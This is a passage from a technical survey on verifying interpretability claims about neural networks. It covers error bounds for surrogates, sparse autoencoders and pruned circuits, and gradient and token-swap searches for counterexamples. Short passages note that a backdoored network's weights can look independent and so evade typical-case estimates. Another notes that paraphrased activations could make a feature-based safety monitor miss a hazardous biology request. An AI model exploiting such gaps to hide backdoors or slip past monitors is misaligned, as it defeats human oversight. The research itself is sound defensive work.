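Gross and colleagues suggest that relaxing the worst-case ablation to a guarantee for the typical case might help with compounding error. They cite work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022) on presuming that quantities are independent.

The four leftover matrices show what this could gain. If the entries of $A$ and $B$ were independent with mean zero, and $A$ and $B$ shared $n$ dimensions, then on average

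$$\|AB\|^2=\frac{\|A\|^2\|B\|^2}{n},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm. The worst-case inequality lacks the division by $n$. The product of the four Frobenius norms is 1,932, and the matrices share 32 dimensions at three places, so the estimate is $1932/32^{1.5}$, or 10.7. The true value is about 12.

The gap between the worst-case bound and the estimated error grows with depth. Each additional 32 by 32 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 4.4, like the middle two, multiplies the bound by 4.4 and the estimated error by 0.78.

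But the estimate is not a bound. If the 4,096 entries of the leftover were normally distributed with the estimated overall size, the largest would be about 0.6. The largest entry is actually slightly over 1, so a proof that relied on 0.6 would be invalid for this model.

A dishonest trainer could also exploit the assumption of independence. An estimate of this kind would miss the hidden backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues construct, because the backdoored network's weights only look independent.

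If the estimate is not certain, ordinary sampling is also an alternative. Running one of the four-number models on 10,000 random sequences would give its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, without requiring any explanation of the weights. Typical-case estimates would be more useful for events too rare to appear in a sample, but, like any average, they would not cover inputs that an attacker constructs.

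## Bounding the error of replacement networks and pruned circuits

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a network or for one part of it. People study the surrogate because it is easier to handle, then make claims about the original. Such a claim carries over only if there is a bound on how far the two can differ on the inputs the claim covers. Suppose that on all of these inputs, every score of a classifier is within $\delta$ of the surrogate's score for the same label. If the surrogate always scores one label more than $2\delta$ above every other, then the original always scores that label highest too.

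### Dropping eigenvectors

For one bilinear layer, the error of a simplified formula can be computed exactly. An output of the layer is $\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$, so leaving out a set $S$ of eigenvectors changes it by the sum of the terms in $S$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the squares $(v_i\cdot x)^2$ add up to at most $\|x\|^2$. Hence

$$\text{error}\le\max_{i\in S}|\lambda_i|\,\|x\|^2.$$

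The error reaches this limit when the input lies along the dropped eigenvector with the largest $|\lambda_i|$. Keeping the terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues therefore gives the smallest worst-case error for a given number of terms.

The earlier example $(2x_1+x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$ has eigenvalues 4.5 and −0.5. If the −0.5 term is dropped, the remaining formula gives 0 at $(1,-1)$, while the layer outputs $1\times(-1)=-1$. The error equals the bound, $0.5\times2=1$, so the bound is tight here. The shortened formula is a positive multiple of a square, so it is never negative, but this guarantee does not carry over to the layer. The same would be true for any negative dropped eigenvalue, however close to zero. The error bound does guarantee that the layer's output is never below $-0.5\,\|x\|^2$.

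One can also shorten the formula for all outputs at once. Pearce and colleagues flatten the layer's weights into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then write it as a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a singular value. The vector of all products $x_ix_j$ has Euclidean norm $\|x\|^2$, so dropping some of these matrices changes the output vector by at most the largest dropped singular value times $\|x\|^2$.

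### How the error grows through later layers

At $(3,1)$ the full formula gives 35 and the shortened one gives 36, an error of 2.9%. If the next layer squares this number, the results are 1,225 and 1,296, and the error is 5.8%. Another squaring raises it to 11.9%. In general, suppose the second layer receives the vector $h$ in the original and $\hat h$ in the surrogate, and let $R$ be the interaction matrix of one of its outputs. Then

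$$h^TRh-\hat h^TR\hat h=(h-\hat h)^TR\,(h+\hat h).$$

The error after the second layer is therefore at most $\|h-\hat h\|\,(\|h\|+\|\hat h\|)$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $R$. On a ball of radius $r$, both $\|h-\hat h\|$ and $\|h\|+\|\hat h\|$ can grow like $r^2$, so the bound can grow like $r^4$.

When several layers have surrogates, each adds an error of its own. Let $L_k$ be the most that the original layer $k$ can stretch the distance between two inputs, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the worst error of its surrogate. The distance $e_k$ between the original and surrogate activations after layer $k$ satisfies

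$$e_k\le L_k\,e_{k-1}+\epsilon_k.$$

With twelve layers and $\epsilon_k=0.1$ in each, the formula gives 1.2 if $L_k=1$ and about 410 if $L_k=2$. The bound $\epsilon_k$ must hold on the activations that the earlier surrogates pass to layer $k$, which the original model may never produce. If $\epsilon_k$ holds only on the original model's activations, then $L_k$ has to be the stretching factor of the surrogate layer.

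### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The neurons in a language model's ordinary layers often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Replacement networks have many more hidden neurons, of which only a few are active at a time. The two common kinds compute the same formula,

$$r(h)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to make $r(h)$ close to $h$ itself, and a transcoder to make $r(h)$ close to the output of the ordinary layer that receives $h$. The autoencoders and transcoders for GPT-2 have 24,576 hidden neurons, or features, for vectors of 768 entries.

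People interpret the model by reading the labels of its active features, which can go wrong when the input changes slightly, as in the synonym swaps described earlier. Ladner and Althoff used an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model to examine the word "culture" in a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features concerned biology. They searched the convex hull of the activations for versions of the sentence with one word replaced by a synonym, and found a vector for which all four features dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those labels would have missed the request. However, they do not report a sentence that produces this vector.

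Their framework measures how well a replacement network matches the layer it describes. The replacement is $\delta$-equivalent to the layer on a set of activations if, for every vector in the set, corresponding entries of the two outputs differ by at most $\delta$. To check this, they build a difference network, which runs the layer and its replacement on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. For an autoencoder, the layer's side passes the input $h$ through unchanged.

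Bounding the difference directly gives much tighter bounds than bounding the two sides separately. If the original outputs a single number $h$ between −1 and 1 and the replacement outputs $0.9h$, separate bounds allow a difference of 1.9. Subtracting first leaves $0.1h$, which is at most 0.1. The verifier does this with linear relaxation, which collapses the replacement's wide hidden layer into a 768 by 768 matrix plus an interval for the error. It then subtracts this matrix from the one for the original layer. For GPT-2, collapsing the hidden layer reduces the computation in this part by a factor of about 32, and a typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

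As before, an attack gives a lower limit on the worst error and a proof gives an upper limit. To find the upper limit, the program first tries to prove that the error never exceeds $\delta=100$. It halves $\delta$ after every proof and doubles it after every failure, then narrows the range between the largest $\delta$ that failed and the smallest that it proved.

### Certified errors by layer

For GPT-2's layer 1, Ladner and Althoff certify that the autoencoder's output is typically within 1 of its input in every entry, which is about as much as adversarial inputs move the model's own activations. Since $\delta$ limits each entry separately, the error's length could still reach $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The limits rise in later layers, which Ladner and Althoff think are too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation. The errors that attacks actually find rise too, so the verifier is not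 the cause of this trend. As expected, the transcoders generally have larger errors than the autoencoders, because they have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

The other models show the same trend with depth, but their certified limits are further from the attacks. One reason is the activation function. The autoencoder for Meta's Llama 3.2 model keeps only the 32 largest hidden values for each input. The verifier determines which features are always among the 32 and which never are, and assumes the worst about the rest. These are the median results for layer 1:

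| Change to the sentence | Undecided features, of 131,072 | Largest error found by attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Full paraphrase | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

For full paraphrases, the verifier can determine almost nothing about which features are on, and the certified limit on the error is ten times the largest error found.

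### Training a replacement to be easier to verify

Ladner and Althoff also retrain GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that includes the size of the verifier's output set. This reduces the certified limit by about 90%. On the original sentences, active features fall from 74 to 14, which should make the interpretation easier to read.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the remaining error is not small. In their test of different loss weights, the default setting gave a median certified limit of about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences the limit was above 870. Training with this loss also costs accuracy close to the original input. When they replaced the sentence-specific sets with boxes of a fixed radius, the retrained autoencoder did worse than the original on the smallest box:

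| Radius of the box | Median certified limit, original | Median certified limit, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only 2 or 3 provably stay in the top 20 throughout the set. Ladner and Althoff think this is mainly because GPT-2 itself is fragile, but the test they use is probably part of the reason too, so the true number could be higher. The test computes the range of each feature's hidden value and certifies a feature if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. But the other features do not all reach their highest values on the same input. For example, if one feature has the value $x+1$ and another has the value $x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 2, the first is always larger. The test cannot certify that it stays on top, because the two ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap.

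Stable features are also not enough by themselves. A replacement network with very large biases on a few harmless features would activate those features on every input, so its interpretation would be stable but uninformative. A small $\delta$ rules this out, but the replacement could still lack a feature for something the model represents, so an unsafe concept could go unnoticed.

### One certificate per layer

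The most important limit on these results is that Ladner and Althoff rebuild the domain at every layer from recorded activations, rather than pushing the previous layer's box through the model.

The certificates therefore do not combine into a bound for a model with replacements in several layers. At layer 6, the box for a typical test sentence has a radius of 0.69. If an earlier replacement is off by 1 in some entry, the vector it passes on can fall outside the next layer's box, where that layer's certificate no longer applies. Bounding the whole model would require boxes large enough to contain the accumulated error, and larger boxes make the certified limits much looser, as the table above shows.

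### Circuits that match the whole network

Circuits need no training, because they are parts of the original network. The usual way to find one is to remove components by replacing their values with a constant such as zero, and to check on sample inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad and colleagues replace the check on samples with a proof. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input, and a verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs over small boxes around three images of the same class. The procedure goes through the components from the last layer to the first and removes one only if the verifier proves that the score for the correct class stays within a set tolerance. If the verifier runs out of time, the component stays, so a timeout can make the circuit larger than necessary but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

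They compared this with the sampling version on four small vision networks, then verified the circuits from both methods. CIFAR-10 contains photographs, GTSRB contains traffic signs, and TaxiNet's network guides an aircraft along a runway.

| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Share of sampled circuits that pass | Size, proved | Time to find, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
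| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits found by proof always pass by construction, and on average they need only one to three more components than those found by sampling. Sampling finds a circuit in less than half a second, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra computing time, at least on boxes this small. On MNIST, the boxes let each pixel change by up to 0.01. When the limit was 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the proved circuits needed 29 of the 34 neurons, so few could be removed.

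The choice of tolerance also affects both the guarantee and the size of the circuit. Keeping the correct class's score within 2 of its original value does not guarantee the same label, because a rival's score can change by any amount. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of their original values, the average circuit grew to 28 neurons. When they only required the winning label to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 12 neurons were enough.

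### Replacing the rest of the network with realistic values

Setting the removed components to zero is arbitrary, since the network may never produce those values together. A patching-robust circuit must stay within the tolerance for every set of values that the full network gives the removed components on some input in the domain. This is like a pessimal ablation restricted to reachable values. To check it, Hadad and colleagues give the full network and the circuit separate inputs. The full network runs on any image in a box, and its activations for the removed components feed into the circuit, which runs on the original image.

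Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting removed components to zero passed this test, depending on the dataset. When the components were set to their average values instead, between 33% and 63% passed. The provable version always passes by construction, and on MNIST it had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for the version that sets components to zero.

The circuits are smaller because the box for the removed components surrounds the same image that the circuit runs on. With a very small box, the removed components get almost the values they would have had anyway, so even an empty circuit would pass. One of Hadad and colleagues' later runs, with a box slightly wider than 0.01, did return an empty circuit, and they excluded it. Patching robustness therefore shows that small changes in the rest of the network do not matter, which is weaker than showing that the rest is unnecessary. On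 CIFAR-10, where the box was three times as wide as on MNIST, the proved circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters.

### What counts as a minimal circuit

A circuit should also be small, and smallness can be defined in several ways. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network that combines six components with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes $x_2$.

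| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1,v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | $v_1$ |

In the locally minimal example, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a working circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time can stop before reaching that smaller circuit. For $n$ components, a binary search needs about $\log_2 n$ proofs to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Going through the components repeatedly until none can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit and needs up to about $n^2/2$ proofs.

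A single pass with $n$ checks finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the pass kept component $c$, the circuit at that moment was unfaithful without $c$. Any subset of the final circuit without $c$ is contained in that unfaithful circuit, so it is unfaithful too. The toy network violates this condition, since $v_1$ is faithful alone but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not.

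Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the circuit has to pass the input and patching tests together, the patching domain contains the input domain, and any combination of component values from different inputs can also be produced by a single input. Two neurons that both compute $x$ violate the last requirement because they are always equal, so no single input gives one of them 0 and the other 1. Ordinary trained networks will rarely meet this requirement exactly. When they don't, the guarantee of minimality does not apply, but the proof that the circuit matches the network still holds.

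Under the same condition, one can also prove a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. A group of components is a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks the agreement. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection that does. For the 34-neuron network, testing every group of up to three neurons takes as many as 6,579 proofs. The limit sometimes equalled the size of the circuit from the single pass, which proved that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

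### The complexity of finding a circuit valid on every input

With 34 components there are $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, possible circuits, and checking even one of them is hard in the worst case. The earlier encoding of logic formulas as networks shows why. Let $c(x)$ be the sum of its clause neurons, let $s(x)$ be the sum over all inputs of the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$, and define

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-c(x)-s(x)\big).$$

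If the formula has a solution, both sums are zero at that solution and $N=1$. If it has no solution, take any input $x$ and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is false at the rounded point, so its neuron equals 1 there. Moving back to $x$ lowers that neuron's value by at most $s(x)$, so $c(x)+s(x)\ge1$ and $N(x)=0$.

If we add $N$ to the output of any network, the circuit that leaves $N$ out agrees with the resulting network on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking a circuit is therefore co-NP-hard, for any tolerance below 1. Finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard, since for the network $N$ alone the empty circuit works exactly when the formula has no solution. Asking whether a circuit of a given size exists has the form "is there a circuit such that for every input the outputs agree", which puts the problem in $\Sigma_2^p$, a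 class that contains both NP and co-NP and that most complexity theorists expect to be larger than either. The binary search for quasi-minimal circuits comes from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham's 2025 work on the complexity of circuit discovery.

### Checking that a compressed network matches the original

Developers compress networks to make them run faster, either by removing neurons or by rounding weights to a few bits. Certifying a compressed network means proving that its output stays within $\delta$ of the original's. This is the same kind of claim as for a circuit and is just as hard to certify in the worst case, but several easier cases are common in practice.

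For polynomial networks, the bounds from the comparison of whole networks apply. They are exact for one bilinear layer and looser for deeper networks.

Some ways of compressing a ReLU network leave its output unchanged on a given domain. If interval bounds show that a neuron's input is never positive there, the neuron can be removed. If they show that its input is never negative, the neuron is linear there and can be merged into the next layer. This is how the two-neuron network from the beginning becomes $2x_2$ on the region $x_1\ge|x_2|$.

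When the weights have only been rounded, comparing matching neurons in the two networks works better than bounding each network separately. Suppose the original computes $1.03\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.97x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and rounding turns it into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Separate bounds only show that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they could differ by 1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.03, and ReLU never increases that difference. Rounding the output weight adds at most $0.03\times0.97$, so the outputs differ by at most 0.06. The true maximum difference is 0.0009. In a deep network, this bound grows from layer to layer like the errors of the other surrogates, so a verifier may still need branch-and-bound to prove a useful tolerance.

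## Searching for an input that breaks the claim

When a verifier runs out of time, the claim may be true but hard to prove, or some input may break it. A falsification search looks for such an input by optimising over the domain. It usually takes far less computation than a proof, and anyone can check an input it finds by running the network on it.

### Turning an explanation into a number

The procedure has four steps:

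1. Write the explanation as a prediction that a program can compute for any input.
2. Define a gap, a number that is zero when the network matches the prediction and grows as the two diverge.
3. Maximise the gap over the domain.
4. Check that the winning input belongs to the domain, and run the original network on it.

The first step is often the hardest, because explanations in words leave a lot open. Take the claim "this classifier ignores the pixels at the edge of the image". One way to make it precise is to predict that every class score stays the same when only edge pixels change. If $s_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $m$ is a change confined to the edge pixels, the gap is

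$$\max_c|s_c(x+m)-s_c(x)|,$$

and the search varies both $x$ and $m$.

For the claim "this circuit performs the task", the prediction is that the circuit's next-token probabilities $q$ equal the full model's probabilities $p$. The usual gap is the KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. If the model is certain of one token, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives that token.

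### Climbing the gap with gradients

On a continuous domain, the standard method is projected gradient ascent. The program starts at some point, computes the gradient of the gap, and takes a step in the direction that increases it. If the step leaves the domain, the program moves to the nearest point inside, which for a box means clipping each coordinate to its limits. Many versions use only the sign of each gradient entry, so every coordinate moves by the same amount.

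The two-neuron network from the beginning, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows how this works. The claim is that $f=2x_2$ when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the gap is $|f-2x_2|$. Where $x_2>|x_1|$, the gap equals $x_2-x_1$, so it grows as $x_1$ falls and $x_2$ rises. With steps of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

| Step | Point | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0.2,\,0.6)$ | 0.4 |
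| 1 | $(-0.3,\,1)$ | 1.3 |
| 2 | $(-0.8,\,1)$ | 1.8 |
| 3 | $(-1,\,1)$ | 2 |

The earlier bound showed that the gap never exceeds 2 on this square, so the search has found the worst case.

### Swapping tokens in text

Tokens are discrete, so a search over text replaces whole tokens. In each round, the program computes the gradient $d$ of the gap with respect to the embedding at each position. Replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ should change the gap by about $(e'-e)\cdot d$. One gradient computation gives this estimate for every single-token replacement, about 500,000 of them for a ten-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary. The program runs the model on the few hundred replacements with the best estimates, keeps the one that does best, and repeats.

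Running the shortlisted prompts is necessary because the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if the gap is $4x_1x_2$ and the current token has the embedding $(1,0)$, the gradient is $(0,4)$. The estimated gain is then 4 for tokens with embeddings $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, but the true gains are 0 and 4.

A search that swaps one token at a time can also get stuck. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from different positions, each holding a token with value 0 or 1, then at $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero and neither swap alone changes the gap, but changing both tokens raises it to 4. Trying all pairs of replacements would avoid this, but a ten-token prompt has about 114 billion of them.

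The winning input is already a token sequence, so the program doesn't have to search for matching text, as it would with a vector from a convex hull. If the domain is text, the program should still convert the tokens to text and back, because the tokenizer may split that text into a different sequence.

### Searches that fail without warning

In the two-neuron network, the gap is 0 at $(0.8,0.3)$ and at every nearby point. The gradient there is zero, so a search that starts at this point stops immediately and reports no violation. The same happens for a quarter of all starting points in the square. Restarting from several random points makes failure much less likely, since four independent runs all fail with probability 1/256.

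Restarts don't help when the output is constant over nearly the whole domain. One example is a unit built like the 4,000-input network described earlier, which outputs 1 only if a weighted total of its inputs is positive. If each input can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the total at a random input is around −1,500, so small changes leave the output at 0. The search can succeed by increasing the total instead of the output. The total's slope is 1 for each input in the first block and −2 for each in the second, so one full step reaches an input that makes the unit output 1.

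A search that moves uphill can also end at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum. The function $(x+0.2)^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1 reaches 1.44 at the right end and 0.64 at the left end. A run that starts below −0.2, as 40% of random starts do, ends at the left. With one input, a few restarts solve this. The sum of 50 such terms, each with its own input, has a maximum of 72. The claim "the output never exceeds 70" is therefore false, but a run refutes it only if at most two of the 50 inputs start below −0.2, which happens about once in 200 million runs. In this case, switching one input at a time to the opposite end of its interval and keeping every improvement reaches 72 after at most 50 switches.

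A search domain that is too small leaves out inputs that matter, as with the network that looked like it computed a maximum, but only on positive numbers. If the domain is too large, the input the search finds may not be a real one. Errors in the code, such as a gradient that a rounding operation sets to zero, can also make the search report no violation when one exists. It therefore helps to plant a violation of known size and check that the search finds it, and to see whether the largest gap still grows when the number of steps doubles.

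### Bracketing the true worst case

A counterexample refutes the claim only as stated. The point $(-1,1)$ refutes "$f=2x_2$ on the square, with tolerance 1". It does not refute the same claim with tolerance 2, or the exact claim on the region $x_1\ge|x_2|$. One bad input also does not refute a claim about an average.

A failed search gives only a lower limit on the true worst gap $h^*$, so it needs a proved upper limit beside it:

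$$h_{\text{found}}\le h^*\le h_{\text{proved}}.$$

The maximum cut network for a triangle is an example. Its output reaches 2 at the corner $(1,0,0)$, and the eigenvalue bound is 2.25. The claim "the output never exceeds 1.9" is therefore false, and "never exceeds 2.3" is proved. "Never exceeds 2.1" is true because no input gives more than 2, so searching cannot find a counterexample, but proving it requires a tighter bound. Someone who doesn't know the true maximum cannot tell whether to improve the bound or the search.

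### Adversarial images built from eigenvectors

For a bilinear network, the weights can guide the search for a counterexample. Pearce and colleagues used them to construct changes to digit images that make their classifier answer wrongly, without training or running the network. The score for a digit contains terms $\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$, so adding a multiple of an eigenvector $v_i$ with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ to the image $x$ can raise that score. But eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so this may raise other digits' scores too.

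To avoid this, they took a set of ten top positive eigenvectors and computed a mask $m_i$ for which $v_i\cdot m_i=1$ and $v_j\cdot m_i=0$ for the other nine. The pseudoinverse of the matrix of eigenvectors gives such masks. Adding $\alpha m_i$ to the image then changes only one of the ten terms, which becomes

$$\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x+\alpha)^2.$$

For example, let $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.8,0.6)$. Moving one unit along $v_1$ raises $v_1\cdot x$ by 1 but also raises $v_2\cdot x$ by 0.8. The mask $(1,-\tfrac43)$ raises $v_1\cdot x$ by 1 and leaves $v_2\cdot x$ unchanged, but its length is 1.67, compared with 1 for $v_1$. The mask also points in a different direction from $v_1$, which is why the masks for digits do not look like digits.

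Masks for the digit 3 reduced the classifier's accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels randomly shuffled, and made it misread more images as 3s, even though the network had been trained with added noise. In a network trained without noise, the researchers restricted the mask to edge pixels that have ink in fewer than 1% of images. The mask still caused errors, which refutes the claim that the network ignores the edge.

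Each mask is the same for every image, so the masks are not a worst-case search. For a network with one bilinear layer, the exact worst change within a ball is easy to compute, so the masks are more useful as starting points for a search in deeper networks and for showing which learned pattern causes an error. They can contain negative values, which push black pixels below zero, so a claim about real images needs a check after clipping.

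### Features that change under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff searched for activations that change which features of a replacement network are strongest. They tested GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In each sentence they chose a word with many dictionary senses and recorded its activations across the sentence's paraphrases. They then ran projected gradient ascent over the smallest box containing those activations, with 200 steps from each of four starting points.

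They measured the overlap between the twenty strongest features before and after, as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay, and 0.13 means that about 5 do. These are the averages over all layers for the sparse autoencoders:

| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
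|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Ladner and Althoff conclude that almost all the dominant features change under full paraphrase. Their headline figures, a 73% drop for one synonym and a 95% drop for a paraphrase, come from the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. Many features change in the other families, but in the Gemma and Llama models more than half remain on average.

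The worst overlap in the box is at most 0.13, but the worst overlap among real paraphrases could be higher, because the box also contains many vectors that no paraphrase produces. The same is true of the worst-layer overlaps quoted earlier.

In the example about culturing a sample, the search also ended at a vector, not a sentence. A list of the strongest features changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Ladner and Althoff instead lowered the hidden values of the four biology features directly, taking 300 steps from each of eight starting points. At the vector they found, only three of the original eight strongest features remained on the list.

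### Published circuits tested on their worst prompts

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it matches its model on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests how badly three published circuits do in the worst cases. The first is the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John. The second completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

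Each circuit is a set of connections between the model's components. To run a circuit on a prompt, the program replaces the values on all other connections with their values on a second prompt from the same task. The gap is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts, and tested all one million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean gap | 99th percentile | Largest found |
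|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Parameter names | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are large. If the model were certain of the right name, a gap of 5.15 (in natural logarithms) would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of 0.6%. The test is harsher than the original one, in which the two prompts of a pair differed only in the names. Here they can also differ in place and object.

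The worst pairs for the Mary and John circuit often involve romantic objects, "kiss" or "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. For the parameter-name circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs share one replacement prompt, which contains the parameter "file", and the circuit tends to predict "file" even when the original prompt does not contain it.

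The circuit for years did better, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. Its largest gaps arise when the original year is late in the century and the replacement year is early. If the original year ends in 98, only 99 is a valid answer, while a replacement ending in 01 allows 98 answers. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid answers and the circuit followed the replacement, the gap would be $\log 98$, about 4.6, which is not far below the largest gap found.

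All these counterexamples are real prompts from the task, so they refute the claim that the circuits match their models on every such pair. But the test only draws pairs and ranks them, without optimising. Random draws can give an upper limit on a percentile. If $n$ independent gaps are sorted, the $k$-th smallest lies below the true 99th percentile only if at least $k$ of the gaps do, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution. With 1,049 draws and $k$ at 99.5% of them, the $k$-th smallest is a valid upper limit with 95% confidence. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers count them as only 1,000 draws. This method can't limit the largest gap, however many pairs are drawn, because a sample would usually miss a failure that occurs on one pair in a billion.

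### Descriptions that fit only the training data

A simplified model can match the original on all of the training data and still fail elsewhere. If every training input of the two-neuron network satisfied $x_1\ge|x_2|$, the formula $2x_2$ would match the network on all of them but fail on most of the square. Similarly, if a simplified version of a digit classifier dropped an eigenvector that lies on the edge pixels, it would reproduce nearly every test output, but an image with ink along that eigenvector would produce the full error.

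Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone makes up a separate set of weights for each training example that gives the right output on that example, and declares it the only set that matters there. This description reproduces every training output, but it is a lookup table, so it does not show how the network works or what it does on a new input.

### Attacking the parts of an explanation instead of the input

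Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, rules out such tables by requiring that any parts of the network it labels as unimportant on an example can actually be removed. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces $u_cv_c^T$ plus a small remainder. A second neural network reads the model's activations on a text and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The test multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed.

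The claim is that the model's output stays the same for every permitted choice of these numbers. During training, the method picks them partly at random and partly by gradient ascent on the KL divergence, and it adjusts the pieces and the importance network to make that divergence small. Testing every combination is stricter than only testing the removal of all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both have to count as important.

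In the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier, about 10,000 pieces stayed in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token. The original model's loss is 2.71. With unimportant pieces randomly removed, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. With every piece of zero importance removed and the rest kept whole, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12%. The pieces therefore capture much of the model's behaviour on ordinary text, but the predictions are clearly worse.

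The result changes when the search for bad combinations gets more steps:

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The divergence is 49 times as large after 320 steps as after 20, so stopping at 20 would have made the description seem fairly robust. Nothing in the table suggests that the divergence has stopped growing. The search also had to use the same settings for all 128 sequences in a batch, so the worst case with separate settings for each sequence is at least as bad.

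Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack. Suppose that 9,800 unimportant pieces each shift some score by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing them all leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random half typically shifts it by about 0.05. An adversary that removes only the pieces pushing the score up shifts it by 4.9. The small effects are real, but they add up to a large shift only for very particular combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might perform, on the data that person cares about. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

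In all these tests the text comes from a dataset, and the importance values come from a network trained on such data. On an unusual prompt, the importance network could mark a piece as unimportant when the output depends on it. A search over inputs would look for such prompts by solving

$$\max_{x\in D}\;\max_{g(x)\le m\le1}\;D\big(f(x;W)\,\|\,f(x;W_m)\big),$$

where $W_m$ is the set of weights after the removals $m$. The inner maximum is already large on ordinary text, so a more informative version would fix $m$ to a removal that people use, such as dropping every piece of zero importance, and run a token-swap search over $x$.

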